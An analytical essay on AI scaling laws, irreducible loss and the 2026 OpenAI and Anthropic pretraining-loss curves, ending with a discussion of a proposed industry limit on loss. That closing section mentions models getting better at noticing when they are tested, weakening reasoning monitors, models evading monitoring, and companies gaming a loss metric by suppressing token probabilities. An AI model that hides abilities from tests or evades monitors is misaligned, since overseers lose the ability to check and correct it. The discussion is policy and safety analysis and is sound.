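Ord argues that straight lines on logarithmic axes make progress look efficient even when it takes rapidly growing amounts of compute. OpenAI's chart for its reasoning model o1 shows accuracy on mathematics problems rising steadily, but each equal step along the horizontal axis multiplies the compute. In OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, the loss fell from 6 to 3 as compute rose by a factor of a million. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord says that halving the loss again would take another million times as much compute.

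*On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) makes a similar calculation. With an exponent of 0.1, halving the loss takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the resources. The paper mentions critics' objection that developers are not necessarily trying to bring the loss to zero and often stop training early to prevent overfitting.

The irreducible loss gives a better reason not to measure progress by halvings of the total loss. Half of Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.92 nats is 0.96, which is below every fitted floor for that model. If those floors are even roughly right, no predictor could reach it. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so with a floor of 1.69, even a perfect predictor would have an accuracy of only 0.59. A positive floor is also enough to produce the bend in the Chinchilla curve, which Ord takes as a sign of even worse scaling.

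Subtracting the floor makes the numbers less extreme, but Ord's main point still holds. If a training run costs $100 million, halving its reducible loss at constant prices costs about $9 billion, and halving it again costs about $800 billion. Better algorithms help, but Ord argues that they lower the cost by a constant factor without improving the exponent. This fits most changes to the transformer, though not the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which raised the exponent. Ord wrote in February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, that steady gains from exponentially growing inputs cannot continue forever. That is surely true, but Ord does not say when the gains will end, and accepts that the rewards might justify very high costs before then.

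Narayanan and colleagues argued that models of GPT-4's class had already used most of the readily available text, so further scaling would need new ideas, such as training on video. The proposed replacement for scaling, using more compute when the model answers, helps with mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, but they saw little reason for it to help with writing or translation. In their own experiments, they generated many solutions to a coding task and kept one that passed a check. When the checker was slightly unreliable, performance often peaked after about ten attempts and then fell.

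They nevertheless thought it was premature to say that scaling had stopped working, though some of their evidence soon became outdated. In late 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 24% on their test of whether AI agents can reproduce published research, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, scored 38%. Reasoning models can now do long tasks of this kind.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker questions whether larger models are better. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she examines rules that treat a model as riskier once its training compute passes a set level, and asks whether that level marks a change in risk. Dubach recounts in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker later argued that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, and that compact models regularly beat much larger predecessors on a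 public leaderboard.

The point about prediction is consistent with how hard it is to forecast task scores from loss. The leaderboard is weaker evidence that size had stopped helping, because the compact models were also newer and had better data and training methods. Their results show that developers can make up for a smaller model in other ways. Showing that size itself had stopped helping would require training small and large models with the same recipe.

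### Why a smooth curve does not guarantee general intelligence

Optimists can misread the same curve. According to NDTV, much of the technology industry bet that more computing power and data would "inevitably" bring greater leaps in AI. A scaling law predicts only that the loss will approach a constant if the inputs keep growing and the trend holds. Predicting general intelligence from it requires further assumptions about which abilities come with a lower loss and whether they appear before the money or training text runs out.

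In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, Beren argues, from a practitioner's judgement rather than measurements, that predicting web text and doing research become less closely related as models improve. A weak model gets better at both when it learns grammar and basic facts. A stronger one may use much of its remaining capacity on forum styles and celebrity gossip before it learns advanced mathematics, which is rare on the web. More scale should still improve its mathematics, but extremely slowly.

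Developers can speed this up by choosing text that contains more of what they want the model to learn. Beren thinks this explains much of the improvement in small models. It also means that some of the improvement people credit to scale comes from changing the training text.

The claim that "there is no wall" is weaker than it sounds. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* formally defines a wall as a negative exponent, which would mean that more data made the model worse. By that definition, there would be no wall even if a thousandfold increase in data lowered the loss by only 1%.

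A trend can also end for reasons that don't show up in its past values. Processor clock speeds rose for decades and then levelled off in the 2000s, when further increases produced too much heat to be worthwhile. AI companies could likewise stop enlarging pretraining runs because another investment offers a better return, and no one could predict that from the loss curve.

### Capability indices after the reports

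Overall progress did not slow down. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Here are some of the scores, rounded to whole points:

| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (GPT-3 with post-training) | January 2022 | 105 |
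| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 |

GPT-4.5, the released version of Orion, scored 11 points higher than GPT-4. That gain was about half of GPT-4's gain over InstructGPT, which supports the reports that Orion was a smaller step. The comparison is rough because GPT-4's score has an uncertainty range of about 18 points and the models differed in post-training. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model probably similar in scale to GPT-4, scored higher than GPT-4.5 and came out two months earlier. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning had become a better way to raise benchmark scores than a larger pretraining run alone.

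Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration on four measures and found it on three: the index, METR's measure of task length and a combined mathematics score. All three were best described by separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It was based on WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. It included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

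The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Abilities that are harder to check may not have improved as fast. None of the four measures includes pretraining loss, and their results would be much the same whether or not that loss had stayed on its curve.

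## The loss curves OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The losses hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell steeply in 2026. Pachocki also proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied twelve days later with a loss curve for his company's models, and pointed to models with almost the same loss but very different abilities. Pachocki acknowledges that the irreducible loss for OpenAI's test text is unknown. Without it, OpenAI's curve does not show how much of the reducible loss is gone.

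### Losses on OpenAI's own code

Pachocki thinks of a language model as a compressor. A program can use the model's probabilities to store a token of probability p in about log₂(1/p) bits, so a lower loss means a smaller file. In Pachocki's view, the methods companies use to build AI products mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training better compressors. If so, loss is the natural way to track progress.

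The published losses are for base models on code from OpenAI's internal codebase. OpenAI had earlier forecast GPT-4's loss on its own code too. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on that model, called the codebase their best held-out text because they know it isn't public. A model that has never seen this code cannot lower its loss by memorising it. But outsiders cannot repeat the measurement, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small.

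*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 nats per token for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. The geometric mean probability assigned to the correct token was about 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the later model. It would be about 50% at a loss of 0.69.

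Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 came nearly three years after GPT-4 but had almost the same loss, and that GPT-5.5 was close to GPT-4.5. This flat stretch fits the 2024 press reports of disappointing pretraining runs. But OpenAI would have got the same result by building successive products on base models of similar quality, so it doesn't mean that a scaling law had failed. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the later fall in loss as evidence that pretraining still has room to improve.

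### The break in early 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, plots the losses of 13 models against their dates and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 nats a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 nats would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and just under one year at the later rate.

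The factor of 7.1 is uncertain because there are only 13 points and the breakpoint comes from the fit. METR later gave a range of about 4 to 10, depending on the fitting method, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers a fairly ordinary explanation for the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In about March 2026 it finished a model called Spud, which Greg Brockman of OpenAI described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Larger runs could then follow quickly, because the company had more computing power than its earlier models had used. gw doesn't claim this is definitely true, but treats it as the default explanation.

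If gw is right, part of the steep fall is OpenAI catching up, and the fall should slow once OpenAI has used its backlog of ideas and hardware. The average fall over the whole period was much slower. From GPT-4 to the model with a loss of 0.76, the loss fell by 0.15 nats in roughly three and a half years, or about 0.04 a year.

Toby Ord, who had earlier questioned the efficiency of scaling, suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement. Recent models train on more code, so a test on code may exaggerate how much they have improved in general. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of open models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, all from after the models' training data ended. The losses on the three correlated strongly, which is decent evidence that the choice of code matters little for open models, but OpenAI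 may have changed its training mixture more than the developers of open models did. Mowshowitz also doubts that the break is an artefact but does not rule it out.

A change of tokeniser may also have distorted the curve. OpenAI moved from the cl100k tokeniser to o200k with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. The newer tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, which usually means fewer tokens for the same text and a higher loss per token. If a model's total loss on a file is 910 nats, and the file takes 1,000 tokens with the old tokeniser and 950 with the new one, the loss per token rises from 0.91 to 0.96 even though the model predicts the text equally well. An uncorrected switch could therefore have hidden some progress after GPT-4 and made the early part of the curve too flat. It could not have caused a sudden fall in 2026 unless the tokeniser changed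 again.

### Why a curve over time is not a scaling law

A scaling law assumes the training recipe stays the same. OpenAI's curve has dates on its horizontal axis, and the company may have changed its architecture, training text and optimiser between models. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP instead of dates, and suggests some of the gains may come from unglamorous decisions such as how much code to include in training.

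The fitted lines can't continue for long. At 0.156 nats a year, the loss would fall from 0.76 to zero in about five years. If the irreducible loss is 0.6, it would reach that floor in about one year. A scaling curve with that floor would flatten well before then unless compute grew faster and faster.

GPT-4.5 provides a rough check on whether all these models lie on a single scaling curve. In *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff described a convention in which each whole-number step in a GPT model's name stands for a hundredfold increase. If this refers to compute, GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much as GPT-4. Its loss was about 0.876, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's reply. With a floor of 0.6, ten times the compute cut the reducible loss only from 0.31 to 0.276, an exponent of about 0.05. Reaching a loss of 0.76 on the same curve would take about 500,000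 times GPT-4's compute, or about 80,000 times with a floor of 0.3.

No company could have used that much compute by 2026, so either better methods and data account for much of the later improvement, or OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 unusually inefficiently. The second is a real possibility, since gw describes OpenAI as struggling with pretraining during those years.

### How much reducible loss is left

Suppose, for simplicity, that the improvement from 0.91 to 0.76 had come from compute alone. With a floor of E, the share of the reducible loss removed is

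0.15/(0.91 − E),

and the compute has to grow by a factor of

((0.91 − E)/(0.76 − E))^(1/γ),

where γ is the exponent. The table assumes that γ is 0.15, about the value that the original Chinchilla constants imply. The last column repeats the calculation for the next step, from 0.76 to the middle of Pachocki's 0.68 to 0.70 window.

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss removed, 0.91 to 0.76 | Compute multiple, 0.91 to 0.76 | Compute multiple, 0.76 to 0.69 |
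|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 3 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 25% | 7 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 37% | 21 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 48% | 82 | 46 |
| 0.7 | 71% | 4,200 | Impossible |

The published losses are compatible with every row of the table. If the floor is 0.3, OpenAI has removed a quarter of GPT-4's reducible loss, and the next step takes little compute. If the floor is 0.6, OpenAI has removed almost half, and a step half as large takes another 46 times as much compute.

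The table exaggerates the effect of the floor because it holds the exponent fixed, whereas a real fit would estimate the two together. The rate at which loss falls with compute is the exponent times the reducible loss. Suppose smaller runs had shown this rate at a loss of 0.91, and a floor of 0.6 with an exponent of 0.15 matched it. A floor of 0.3 would then need an exponent of about 0.076. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would be equivalent to about 40 times the compute instead of 7, which is much closer to the 82 for the higher floor. The two curves would still give different forecasts, since getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take 9 times as much compute with the lower floor and 46 times with the higher one.

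The floor also affects how surprising the 2026 fall is. At METR's later rate, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about a year. Ord cites estimates that effective compute grows about 12-fold a year. If the fall required 7 times as much effective compute, ordinary growth is enough to explain it, and the flat years before it need explaining instead. If it required 82 times as much, something very unusual happened in 2026.

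The losses show only that the entropy of this code is at most about 0.76 nats per token, apart from sampling error. Luo and colleagues used different code and a different tokeniser, so the floors they fitted don't help narrow this range.

OpenAI is much better placed to estimate the floor because it could train models of several sizes with one recipe and measure the loss of each on this codebase, much as it did for the GPT-4 forecast.

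### Models with equal losses and different scores

Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic who led OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling laws, published the reply on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

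The next table compares base-model losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as oaoage reports them. The Claude losses come from a separate series.

| Model | Pretraining loss (nats per token) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
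| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with practically no difference in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Knowing the floor would not change the comparison, since models with equal losses on the same text also have equal reducible losses. Better pretraining did help. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and neither was a reasoning model. But o1 and o3 both scored higher than GPT-4.5 from a worse starting point.

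These figures are hard to reconcile with the view that loss tracks most of what matters, at least for 2023 to 2025. They are weaker evidence against Pachocki's claim about what happened next. Reinforcement learning builds on a base model, so a better base model may have made the mathematical results of 2026 possible even though it was not sufficient for them. We cannot tell from the published curves how much the base model and reinforcement learning each contributed.

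METR found that the break in OpenAI's loss does not appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in METR's own index, according to Techkoll. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example when reasoning before an answer. Getting better at this could raise benchmark scores while the loss stays flat, as it did between GPT-4o and o3. The improvement in OpenAI's models might then have come more from this skill before 2026 and more from pretraining afterwards, with little change in the overall pace. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

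Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but METR finds the break less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had already been falling before 2026. Each company measured its losses on its own code, so the levels are not comparable. oaoage reports that only the slopes can be compared, but even this needs care. If one company's tokeniser splits the same code into 1.3 times as many tokens, its loss per token falls 1.3 times more slowly for the same improvement. Loss also falls more slowly, in nats, when it is close to the entropy of the test text than when it is far above it.

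### A limit on loss

Pachocki proposes an industry standard that would set a first limit, measured by perplexity and other metrics, and specify what developers must achieve before exceeding it. One possible condition is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects that practice to work less well as models improve, and expects models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them.

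For the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list the four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges:

- Losses are hard to compare between companies.
- A loss is remote from the evaluations on which a developer could act.
- Loss leaves out advances made after pretraining.
- The floor is unknown.

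The last difficulty makes it hard to know what a limit would permit. Suppose the limit is 0.70 and the best model is at 0.76. If the floor is 0.3, developers could remove 13% of the remaining reducible loss before reaching the limit, and if it is 0.6, they could remove 38%. If the floor is 0.72, no model could reach the limit, so the limit would restrict nothing.

Larsen and colleagues are not very worried by this, because it affects only when to impose a limit and they think AI development should slow down immediately. That answer is reasonable for a single limit at today's level, but less satisfactory for the series of limits Pachocki has in mind, because somebody would have to decide how far apart to set them. Knowing the floor would not settle the spacing either. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and knowing the floor would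 not help anyone predict them.

Comparing companies looks like the easiest of the four difficulties to fix. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so their loss per token would look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that it was not hard to adjust for this by dividing by bytes instead of tokens. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

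Deliberate cheating is a more serious problem. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which could be extremely capable yet have infinite loss on ordinary text. A subtler change might be enough to evade a limit. If a company made its model divide the probability of certain tokens by 1,000, and those tokens made up 1% of the test text, the average loss would rise by ln(1,000)/100, or about 0.07 nats. A model with a true loss of 0.69 would then appear to have a loss of 0.76.

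Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, or by briefly training the model to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Some cases would be harder to judge, because a company might have good reasons to change its tokeniser or to train on something other than next-token prediction, and either change could raise the measured loss. Davidmanheim still thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game.

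A limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to work more on reinforcement learning. According to oaoage, Kaplan warns that this could be the more dangerous route, and Lorica notes that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit.

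Meanwhile, companies could keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them in a large run. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, progress might jump. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang, and point out that almost every proposal for slowing AI creates one. An overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained. They conclude that the proposal would be good, though not as good as some alternatives, and they would support it more strongly if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods. Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including general ability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

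Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. The data cover 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its base model's loss, normalised to remove the effect of the tokeniser. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

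If the same ratio applied to the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would move people and compute to post-training. But gains from post-training might run out without better base models to work on. Ivanov is unsure how well the estimate transfers, particularly to a world with such a limit.

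In Kaplan's figures, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at nearly the same loss, and OpenAI released it less than a year later. That gain is more than three times Ivanov's yearly rate. The two indices appear to have similar scales, since o1 and GPT-4.5 each score almost the same on both. But the gain from GPT-4o to o3 includes the switch to reasoning models, which a company can make only once, and Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models.
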